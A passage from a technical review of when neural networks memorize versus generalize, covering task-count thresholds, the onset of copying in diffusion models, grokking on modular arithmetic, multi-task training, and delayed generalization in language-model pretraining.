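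In another experiment, networks had to learn 3,000 addition pairs along with 3,000 to 6,000 subtraction pairs with random answers. They generalized on addition only when they were about 1,570 times larger than networks trained on addition alone. The proposed explanation is that the random answers use up capacity. However, the required size barely changed with the number of random pairs, which is hard to reconcile with a simple shortage of capacity.

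### Can both trends be right?

The trend in grokking is not settled, since Zhu and colleagues found that the critical amount of data rose with model size. Part of the trend in the addition task could come from slower learning in narrow networks. By Kataria's formula, halving the width lengthens the time to generalize by about 20 percent, which about 10 percent more data would offset. The increase from 3,000 to 4,000 pairs is 33 percent, so slower learning probably does not explain all of it, unless width matters much more near the critical amount of data.

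The opposite trends could also both be real, because only the task-count threshold depends on a difference in how well the memorizing and generalizing solutions fit the data. A weaker complexity penalty lets a network memorize at larger task counts, which raises that threshold. n_crit depends only on which solution is simpler, so weakening the penalty does not move it. In Wurgaft and colleagues' formula, K_mem^β equals K_gen^β only when K_mem equals K_gen, whatever the value of β.

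A weaker penalty in larger networks can thus explain a rising task-count threshold but not a falling n_crit. For n_crit to fall, extra width would have to improve the addition circuit's efficiency more than memorization's. This is plausible because the addition circuit spreads its computation over many neurons, but the width experiments did not test it because they measured accuracy, not the efficiency of each circuit.

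| Explanation | Task-count threshold in a larger network | n_crit in a larger network |
|---|---|---|
| Limited storage | Rises | Rises |
| Race between circuits | Rises if size speeds up memorizing more than generalizing | Not determined by speed alone |
| Fit against simplicity | Rises if the complexity penalty weakens | Unchanged if only the penalty weakens |
| Circuit efficiency | Depends on each circuit's efficiency and on the difference in fit | Falls if size helps the generalizing circuit more |

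The experiments also differ in regularization, since the addition networks had weight decay and the standard regression networks did not. Raventós and colleagues found that weight decay lowers the task-count threshold, but they varied it separately from model size. Training large and small regression networks with the same weight decay would show whether the trend with size persists.

### How a diffusion model memorizes

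To train a diffusion model, experimenters add random noise to images and have a network estimate the noise, which is equivalent to estimating the original image. To generate a new image, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little of it at a time.

For a training set of n images, the denoiser with the lowest training loss has the same form as dMMSE, the memorizing predictor in regression. It averages the stored images aᵢ and weights each by how well it explains the noisy input x:

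estimate = Σᵢ pᵢaᵢ, with pᵢ proportional to exp(−‖x − aᵢ‖² / 2σ²)

Here σ² is the variance of the noise. Suppose the "images" are the single numbers +1 and −1, the noise variance is 1 and the noisy input is 0.5. The estimate is 0.46, as in the regression example. If the images really come from a standard normal distribution, the best denoiser for new images gives 0.5 / (1 + σ²) = 0.25, which is the ridge estimate.

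The two denoisers differ more when little noise is left. With a noise variance of 0.01, the memorizing denoiser turns 0.5 into almost exactly 1, while the generalizing one turns it into about 0.495. In the last steps of generation, the memorizing denoiser therefore moves every image onto a training image.

Marion and Wu (2026), in *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization*, stress that full memorization is incompatible with generalization in diffusion models. A diffusion model that reaches the lowest possible training loss can only produce copies of its training data, whereas a classifier beyond the double-descent peak can fit every noisy label and still predict well on new inputs.

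### Generalization first, copies later

Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, trained networks with 4 million weights on between 128 and 32,768 small grayscale photographs of faces. During training, they generated 10,000 images at a time and measured quality by comparing the statistics of these images with those of real photographs. They counted a generated image as a copy if its nearest training image was less than a third as far away as the second nearest.

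Image quality reached its best level after about 100,000 training steps, regardless of the number of training images, n. The networks began copying training images later, at about step 300 × n, which is about step 610,000 for 2,048 images and step 2.5 million for 8,192. Between these two times, they generated good new images. This interval grows with n because only the start of copying depends on n.

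Favero, Sclocchi and Wyart (2025), in *Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing*, independently found the same linear growth in much larger networks. Their image models had about 500 million weights and were trained on between 2,048 and 16,384 color photographs. By the end of training, 100 percent of the generated images were copies of training images for the smaller training sets, but only 1 percent were for the largest. A text model with 165 million weights, trained to fill in hidden characters, showed the same linear growth.

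Favero and colleagues also trained two models on non-overlapping sets of 2,048 faces and had them generate images from the same random noise. Before memorization began, the two models produced nearly identical images. Afterward, their outputs diverged, and each model's images came to resemble its own training set. This is strong evidence that the early solution reflects the whole population of faces, as ridge regression reflects the whole population of tasks.

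However, models can start memorizing before they have fully generalized. On sequences from an artificial grammar with several levels of rules, models with moderately sized training sets learned only the lowest levels before they began to memorize. With larger sets, they learned the whole grammar first.

### Why more images delay memorization

With more training images, a model makes fewer passes over each one in a given number of steps, which could by itself explain the delay in memorization. Bonnaire and colleagues ruled this out by training on every image at every step. After the same number of steps, all the models had then processed each image equally often, but the time to memorize still grew in proportion to n, the number of training images.

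Both groups' theories instead attribute the delay to how much each part of the solution reduces the training loss. A pattern that all the images share affects every term in the loss, while a correction close to one stored image affects mainly that image's term, which is 1/n of the average. Suppose the model learns the shared pattern at rate 1 and each individual correction at rate 1/n, leaving fractions e^(−t) and e^(−t/n) unlearned after time t. With 1,000 images, the model has learned 99 percent of the shared pattern at t = 5 but only 0.5 percent of the individual corrections. It reaches 63 percent of the corrections at t = 1,000.

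Bonnaire and colleagues derived this separation for a simple network whose first layer stays random, so training adjusts only the second. Its learning speeds fall into two groups, a fast one that does not depend on n and a slow one that produces memorization. When the network has many more random features than training images, learning at the slow speeds takes time proportional to n. Favero and colleagues reached a similar result for kernel regression. They also confirmed the linear growth in networks that learn their own features, a case the kernel theory does not cover.

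*The two clocks and the innovation window* (2026) reports that the time to memorize also grew almost linearly with n in other generative models. The time scaled as n to a power of about 1.0 to 1.1, both in diffusion transformers and in GPT-style models, which predict the next item in a sequence. The smallest GPT-style model memorized sooner than the diffusion model of the same size class.

This differs from the growth rates in experiments that vary M. In Nguyen and Reddy's copying experiment, the time to memorize grew as M^0.7, while Wurgaft and colleagues found that the time of the switch to memorizing grew faster than M. The effect therefore has the same direction in both kinds of experiment, but no single formula describes it.

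### Model size and the end of overfitting

When Bonnaire and colleagues varied the width of a diffusion model's network from 16 to 64, the time to generalize was proportional to 1/width and the time to memorize to n/width, where n is the number of training images. Doubling the width therefore halves both times, and generalization comes first above about 300 images, whatever the width. If the same held for tasks, a threshold set by a race between generalizing and memorizing would not rise with model size. This could be why widening the base regression network had no effect, though Raventós and colleagues did not measure the two speeds.

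Measured in training steps, the interval between generalization and memorization gets shorter as networks grow. *Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples* (2026) reports the same, up to a certain capacity, for models that learn an artificial grammar. These models also tended to memorize common examples before rare ones, so a single memorization time for the whole training set is an approximation.

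Marion and Wu tested networks with 3 million to 201 million weights and confirmed that larger ones memorize sooner. The larger models also produced better images before memorization began. Adding training images also improved quality but delayed memorization. If only the ratio of model size to data mattered, a larger model should have had the same effect as a smaller training set, but the two had opposite effects on quality.

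Bonnaire and colleagues also expect a second threshold, n*, which is the number of training images above which a model cannot memorize however long it trains. In their simple network, n* equals the number of random features. At that point, the network has one trainable weight for each number in its training images. Some overfitting remains above n*, but it is much weaker.

The evidence for n* in realistic networks is less direct. Bonnaire and colleagues trained models for one, three and eight times as long as they took to generalize, and found the smallest training set at which the models produced no copies for each duration. They expect these sizes to approach n* with longer training. With 32,768 images, the training and test losses were still close after 11 million steps. By the 300 × n rule, copies would appear only at about step 9.8 million, shortly before the run ended, so the run was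 too short to show that memorization would never occur.

Gibson and colleagues compare these findings with the two boundaries they found for Markov chains, where the upper threshold also comes from extrapolation.

### What determines the order

Grokking and the diffusion experiments both vary the number of examples n, but networks that grok memorize before they generalize, while diffusion models generalize first. In this respect, diffusion models resemble the networks that generalize transiently at intermediate task counts. The order therefore cannot depend only on whether an experiment varies the number of tasks or the number of examples.

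Whether further training moves a network away from the general solution may depend on whether memorizing can reach a lower training loss than generalizing. It can in diffusion models and in regression with a limited number of tasks, so further training favors memorizing. In modular addition, memorizing has almost no such advantage.

This is a better explanation of which solution lasts than of which forms first. Diffusion models generalize early because every image strengthens the shared pattern. Training probably does little to strengthen the parts of the addition circuit until they work together. Diffusion models trained on fewer than about 300 images also start copying before they reach their best quality, even though memorizing lowers their loss as well. Predicting which solution forms first therefore requires knowing both the difference in loss and how fast each solution is learned.

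Images in a diffusion model are arguably more like tasks than examples, because training draws new noise at every step, so each image supplies unlimited different inputs with the same answer. The formula that diffusion models share with dMMSE supports this view. If it is right, the comparison is weaker evidence about ordinary examples. But it also strengthens the case that whether an item is called a task or an example matters less than what the network gains by storing it.

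Training with noisy labels is a partial test on ordinary examples. Memorizing the wrong labels lowers the training loss, so test error should fall and then rise, as it does at first in double descent over training time. This reasoning does not explain the second fall in test error, because the network still fits the wrong labels.

Marion and Wu found another double descent that remains unexplained. While their models trained on color photographs, the statistical distance between generated and real images fell, rose and fell again. This happened whether they compared the generated images with training images or test images, so a growing gap between the two distances cannot be the cause. To test whether the models learn coarse structure before fine detail, they measured the loss separately at each noise level, but found no meaningful pattern. The double descent did not appear in similar experiments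 on ImageNet, a larger collection of photographs.

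## Experiments that vary tasks, examples and training time together

In a diffusion model, an image can be defined as either a task or an example. The family z = ax + by mod 29 separates the two, with (a, b) as the task and (x, y) as the example input, so the same network can cross one threshold in the number of tasks (M) and another in the number of examples (n). The formula is symmetric, since swapping (a, b) with (x, y) leaves z unchanged. Any difference between the thresholds must therefore come from the training procedure, in which the network receives x and y directly but has to infer a and b.

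### New tasks and new examples in one network

He and colleagues trained transformers with two, four and six layers for 200,000 steps, with a weight decay of 2. In the six-layer network, accuracy on new examples of the training tasks rose with the share of examples used for training, as in grokking. Accuracy on new tasks depended mainly on M, the number of training tasks, and the network began to solve new tasks when trained on 256 of the 841 tasks (30 percent). It needed more training tasks with the larger moduli 37 and 47.

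As the network got better at new tasks, it became less accurate on its training tasks. In theory, this loss should be very small. After one triple, about 9 or 10 tasks still fit for a predictor that stores 256 tasks, compared with 29 for one that considers every possible task. After two triples, usually only one task fits for either predictor. Storing the tasks should therefore help with little more than one answer in a sequence of 32 triples. The loss He and colleagues measured was larger because the network's general method was imperfect.

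They explain the threshold by storage: as M grows, the network can no longer store every task and has to work out the rule from the context. But the network probably doesn't run out of room. With 60 percent of the examples, 256 tasks have about 129,000 answers, which take roughly 630,000 bits to write down, while a six-layer transformer of this width has about 19 million weights. Finding and applying the right rule may be harder than storing it, as Gibson and colleagues concluded for Markov chains, or the general method may form first.

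The value of 256 also depends on how the experimenters chose the tasks. They picked tasks in sets of four that form a rectangle, such as (3, 5), (3, 8), (7, 5) and (7, 8), so that each task shares one coefficient with each of two others in its set. Every batch contained all the tasks equally often, with the same inputs for each. Without these balanced batches, the networks did not learn at all. Even under these conditions the tasks were not equally easy, since one four-layer network learned six of its 256 tasks almost at once and the rest much later.

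### How depth changes the outcome

By the end of training on 256 tasks, the two-layer network had failed to learn new tasks from the context, the four-layer network could solve them, and the six-layer network had learned to solve them and then largely lost the ability. With 512 tasks, all three could use the context to solve new tasks, though the two-layer network was less accurate. Adding layers can thus help a network build a general method and also help it return to memorizing.

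The two-layer network uses a simpler method that He and colleagues call ratio matching. If the context contains (4, 2, 22) and the query is (8, 4), the query is twice the earlier input, so the answer is 2 × 22 = 44, or 15 mod 29. This works only when the query is a multiple of an earlier input. The nonzero inputs fall into 30 groups of multiples, so 31 random examples include at least one from the query's group about 65 percent of the time. The four-layer network also uses ratio matching when it has few examples, but when it has more, it combines several examples, which works for nearly every query.

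Ratio matching requires multiplication mod 29, and the network does this with circles, much as the grokked addition circuit does. Every nonzero number mod 29 is a power of 27, so multiplying numbers means adding their exponents. For example, 2 is 27^15 and 3 is 27^19, so their product is 27^34. The powers repeat every 28 steps, so this equals 27^6, which is 6. Part of the network's first layer arranges numbers in circles by exponent. In networks trained on fewer tasks, these circles were distorted or missing. The resemblance to the addition circuit shows that the two kinds of training can produce similar circuits, but not that they do so for the same reason.

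He and colleagues attribute the fading in the six-layer network to competition between a memorizing circuit and a generalizing one. A network trained on only a few tasks got worse on new tasks as the context grew, because it relied increasingly on a memorized rule that was wrong. With 256 training tasks, the first example in the context raised the loss and later ones lowered it, which suggests that both circuits were active. With 512 tasks, the loss fell from the first example onward.

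If the six-layer network went back to storing rules, it should have lost its accuracy on new tasks but kept it on new examples of the training tasks. The published training curves do not show this directly, because they cover only the training data and new examples of new tasks. Some four-layer networks also got worse at solving new tasks, but not when they were trained on more tasks or more examples of each. The effect of extra examples is surprising if the network stores only the pair (a, b), which takes the same space however many examples there are. It makes more sense if the network also stores individual answers.

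These networks had strong weight decay throughout, so weight decay alone was not enough to preserve the general solution at 256 tasks.

### Two conditions for full generalization

Qchohi and Rossi repeated the experiment on a regular grid. They trained six-layer transformers on 32, 64, 128, 256 and 512 tasks, with between 30 and 80 percent of the examples and four random seeds for each combination. Networks trained on 256 or more tasks solved new tasks on familiar inputs, regardless of the share of examples. To solve new tasks on new inputs, networks needed both a high task count and a suitable share of examples.

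These results are evidence that a network needs enough tasks to learn how to infer a rule and, separately, enough examples to apply the rule to unfamiliar inputs. More examples could not make up for too few tasks, which is evidence against a single threshold in the total amount of data. The same kind of mechanism could still produce both requirements.

The networks with 512 tasks trained for 200,000 steps and all the others for 100,000, so the effect of going from 256 to 512 tasks is mixed with that of longer training. The longer run gave each task about 400,000 training sequences, the same as with 256 tasks. With 32 tasks, each had 3.2 million. The change between 128 and 256 tasks is easier to interpret because the training time was the same, but each task received half as many sequences with 256 tasks as with 128.

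The training method affected how many examples the networks needed more than how many tasks. Some networks were trained in the ordinary way with a weight decay of 1, and others with IVON, which learns a range of plausible values for each weight. Both kinds solved new tasks on familiar inputs once trained on 256 tasks, but the IVON networks solved new tasks on new inputs only when trained on the largest shares of examples. The IVON runs used almost no explicit weight decay, though IVON penalizes complexity in another way, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of weight decay.

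### Uncertainty as a sign of generalization

The main purpose of Qchohi and Rossi was to measure epistemic uncertainty, which is uncertainty caused by not knowing the right weights. They sampled several plausible versions of each network and calculated

epistemic uncertainty = entropy of the average prediction − average entropy of the individual predictions

Entropy measures how spread out a set of probabilities is. Suppose a question has two possible answers. If one version of the network is certain of the first answer and another is certain of the second, their average prediction is 50–50, which has an entropy of 1 bit. Each version's own prediction has an entropy of 0, so the epistemic uncertainty is 1 bit. If both versions predict 50–50, the entropy of the average is still 1 bit, but the epistemic uncertainty is 0 because they agree.

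Epistemic uncertainty was high in networks trained on few tasks and dropped sharply at 256 and 512 tasks, close to where accuracy on new tasks rose. During training, uncertainty peaked before accuracy reached its threshold. Researchers can calculate it without knowing the correct answers, so it could be a convenient early sign that a network is about to generalize.

The drop shows that the sampled versions came to agree, but they could agree and still be wrong. In the ordinarily trained networks, the experimenters varied only the last layer's weights, so the measure leaves out uncertainty about the circuits in earlier layers. Neither the peak nor the drop shows what made the networks generalize.

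### A delay without a memorizing circuit

To explain the timing, Qchohi and Rossi analyzed linear regression with p parameters and n examples, where the ratio r = p/n is below 1. The training inputs vary widely in some directions and very little in others. If ν is the variance in one direction, the error remaining in that direction shrinks in proportion to

exp(−2(nν/σ² + 1/τ²)t)

Here σ² is the noise variance, and 1/τ² is the strength of a pull toward zero, which acts like weight decay. The model is slow to learn directions with a small ν. These directions barely affect the training error because the training inputs hardly vary along them, but they count fully toward the test error because new inputs vary equally in every direction.

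Late in training, most of the remaining error lies in the slowest directions, where ν is close to (1 − √r)². The excess test error (the part that further training will remove) is then 1/(1 − √r)² times the excess training error. The test error therefore reaches a given excess level later than the training error does, by about

log(1/(1 − √r)) / [(n/σ²)(1 − √r)² + 1/τ²]

With r = 0.25, the excess test error is 4 times the excess training error. With r = 0.81, it is 100 times the excess training error, and the delay is 83 times as long as with r = 0.25 if the pull toward zero is negligible.

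This model connects delayed generalization to double descent more directly than to a task-count threshold. The directions that cause the delay when p approaches n also amplify noise at the double-descent peak. But the model has only one task, so it cannot have a threshold in M. It also has fewer parameters than examples and no separate memorizing circuit. Its delay therefore shows that such a circuit is not necessary, but does not establish what causes delayed generalization in the transformers.

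The model also explains why the uncertainty peaks early. Qchohi and Rossi count a prediction as correct if its squared error is below a tolerance ε. Uncertainty is highest when a prediction has a one-half probability of being correct, which happens at an excess error of about 1.10ε. Accuracy reaches 95 percent only when the excess error has fallen to 0.125ε, so the peak always comes first. But in this model, uncertainty is a function of the test error, so the two change together without either causing the other.

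The experiments on the mod 29 family show where the transitions occur but not what causes them, because increasing M changes several of the proposed causes at once. Separating these causes would require interventions on individual circuits, like those of Gibson and colleagues.

### Several operations in one network

Grokking experiments can also combine tasks without holding any task out. In *The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking* (Xu, 2026), a two-layer transformer learned addition and multiplication mod 97 together from half of each table. The operations shared most of the network, but each had its own output layer. Another version added x² + y² as a third task.

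With two operations, addition and multiplication, and a weight decay of 1, the network reached 90 percent test accuracy on both after about 13,000 steps. Multiplication reached it an average of 200 steps before addition, while the timing varied by thousands of steps across random seeds. The two operations therefore seem to generalize only after a change in the part of the network they share. Multiplication also came first at most other strengths of weight decay, but at the weakest, 0.1, addition was ahead on average. With three operations, the gap was sometimes much larger. In one run, multiplication generalized at step 17,900 and addition at step 30,500.

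Networks trained on more operations grokked later. With a weight decay of 1, networks trained on one operation generalized after 2,000 to 3,700 steps, except for those trained on either of two harder operations, which never generalized. Networks trained on two operations took 9,700 to 16,100 steps, and those trained on three took 13,100 to 26,400. Lowering weight decay from 1 to 0.1 made the two-operation networks take about seven times as long, and without weight decay they did not generalize during the runs.

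These are effects on speed, not a task-count threshold. Each output layer is tied to one operation, so the network never has to infer which task it is given, and there is no new task to test it on. With at most three operations, the experiment also provides little evidence about what happens with hundreds. It shows that adding tasks need not make generalization easier when each task requires its own rule.

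### Different kinds of task speed up learning

Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2024), in *Task Diversity Shortens the In-Context Learning Plateau*, found the opposite effect. They use "task" to mean a whole family of rules, such as linear regression, which contains unlimited tasks in this report's sense. A 12-layer transformer learned up to six such families at once. They drew new rules and inputs for every batch, so the network could not succeed by memorizing.

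When networks learn in context, their loss often stays nearly constant for a long time and then drops suddenly. During this plateau, the network identifies the task family but not the particular rule, so it gives the answer that works best on average across the family. For example, it predicts zero if the coefficients in a regression family average zero. The table gives the average number of training steps before the plateau ended. In the parity families, the answer depends on the product of two or three hidden inputs, each +1 or −1.

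| Families trained together | Linear regression | Quadratic regression | Parity of two inputs | Parity of three inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35,600 | 17,100 | Over 1,000,000 | Over 1,000,000 |
| 2 | 13,800 | 9,900 | 26,500 | 60,300 |
| 3 | 4,800 | 5,100 | 6,600 | 9,600 |
| 6 | 1,900 | 2,400 | 2,300 | 3,200 |

The speedup is even larger when measured in linear regression data. Each batch held 64 sequences, divided equally among the families. When linear regression was the only family, the network trained on about 2.3 million linear regression sequences before the plateau ended. With six families, it trained on about 20,000 such sequences, less than a hundredth as many.

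Kim and colleagues suggest that the families share some structure that is hard to learn, and that training on several families together makes it easier to find. To test this, they trained a network on one family until its plateau ended, then switched it to another. The plateau on the new family was much shorter than for a network starting from scratch. They have not identified the shared structure, but it is apparently not just the ability to find and copy an earlier item, because training first on a copying task did not shorten the plateaus much.

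Combining two tasks can shorten the plateau for only one of them. Training on quadratic regression together with sequences generated by a random automaton shortened the regression plateau but not the automaton plateau.

This too is an effect on speed, although it can look like a threshold. An experimenter who stopped at 100,000 steps would conclude that a network needs at least two families to learn parity. If a race between circuits sets the task-count threshold, faster learning of the general method should also lower that threshold. Kim and colleagues did not test this, because they never limited the number of rules. An experiment that fixed M for linear regression and added a second family could test it.

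These results may differ from Xu's because of what the tasks have in common. All the in-context families require a network to infer a rule from examples, while addition and multiplication need different calculations. The data also differ, because the arithmetic networks saw the same examples repeatedly and had to stop relying on memorized answers. The experiments therefore cannot show which difference reverses the effect.

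### Delayed generalization in language models

Language models are a harder case because they train on most of their text about once, rather than fitting a fixed training set over many passes. There is also no agreed number of tasks and no clear line between training examples and new ones. Researchers looking for grokking in language models have had to replace both training and test accuracy with other measures.

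In *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, Li, Fan and Zhou (2025) studied ten versions of OLMoE, an open 7-billion-parameter language model, saved at different points in training. They counted a passage of training text as memorized from the step at which its loss became low and stayed close to its final value. They measured generalization by the model's scores on tests of mathematics, code, common sense and specialist knowledge, after light extra training in following instructions.

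This definition of memorization is much looser than one based on fitting a fixed set of examples. A model that has learned from similar text can accurately predict a passage it has not yet seen, and the definition would still count the passage as memorized. In an arithmetic experiment, success on an unseen example would count as generalization. Li and colleagues acknowledge this difference.

They report "local grokking," in which test scores rise after the loss on related training text has leveled off. They found no single moment when the whole model went from memorizing to generalizing. The model memorized many more passages before its scores improved in mathematics and code than it did for the other two subjects. The delay between memorization and improvement was also longer for groups of passages that the model memorized later.

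The sharp jumps in these results come partly from the method. Li and colleagues grouped test questions by the step at which the model began answering them correctly and consistently, so accuracy on each group has to rise at about that step. They then matched each group of passages with the most similar group of questions. The delay between learning the passages and improving on the questions could still be real, but similar wording does not show that one caused the other.

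They also looked for changes inside the model after the loss leveled off. OLMoE sends each piece of text through a few of its many subnetworks, called experts. After memorization, different passages increasingly used similar sequences of experts, and the choice of experts changed more smoothly from one layer to the next. Both measures correlated strongly with test scores, with absolute values between 0.92 and 0.99. But these correlations come from at most ten versions of one model, and any two quantities that change steadily during training will correlate strongly.

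Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026), in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, object that the extra training makes it unclear how much of the improvement comes from pretraining. They also object to defining grokking without a held-out set. In their own study, they tested small language models, mainly with 60 million parameters, on pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical point. A model is right if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50 percent.

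They replaced the usual split into training and test examples with one based on the shortest phrase that shows each contrast. For "Raymond is selling this sketch" and its incorrect partner, the phrases are "this sketch" and "this sketches." A pair counts as exposed if either phrase appears word for word in the text from the first 2,000 training steps. All other pairs count as unexposed, even though the model has usually seen the same grammatical rule in other sentences.

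For five of the six grammatical contrasts suitable for the test, the models reached 80 percent accuracy on unexposed pairs 100 to 900 steps later than on exposed pairs. The sixth showed no delay, and the experimenters left it out of the main analysis. To check whether the sizes of the two groups could explain the delay, they divided the pairs at random 1,000 times for each contrast and seed. In at least two seeds for each of the five contrasts, the real delay was longer than chance would produce.

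Even with random division, exposed pairs may be easier for reasons unrelated to memorizing the phrase. Phrases that occur in web text probably contain more common words, which a model learns earlier. A pair also counts as exposed if its phrase first appears near step 2,000, when the model may already get it right. Comparing phrases with equally common words, or adding chosen phrases to the training text, would give stronger evidence.

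Muckatira and colleagues also measured how many bits the model would need to encode the correct phrases from unexposed pairs. A phrase to which the model assigns a probability of 1/1,024 takes 10 bits. The number of bits fell mostly during the delay between the two groups and changed little afterward. The model was therefore improving at predicting these phrases throughout the delay, much as the addition circuit forms before test accuracy jumps.

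These delays resemble grokking in the order of events, but they are much shorter than in the arithmetic experiments, and accuracy on unexposed pairs rises without a long period at chance. The cause may also be different. Nanda and colleagues found that grokking on addition tasks requires repeated examples, so the usual explanation does not predict a delay when a model sees each text only once. Varying weight decay and the number of tasks would test whether the mechanisms proposed for smaller networks also operate here, but neither language study varied either one.
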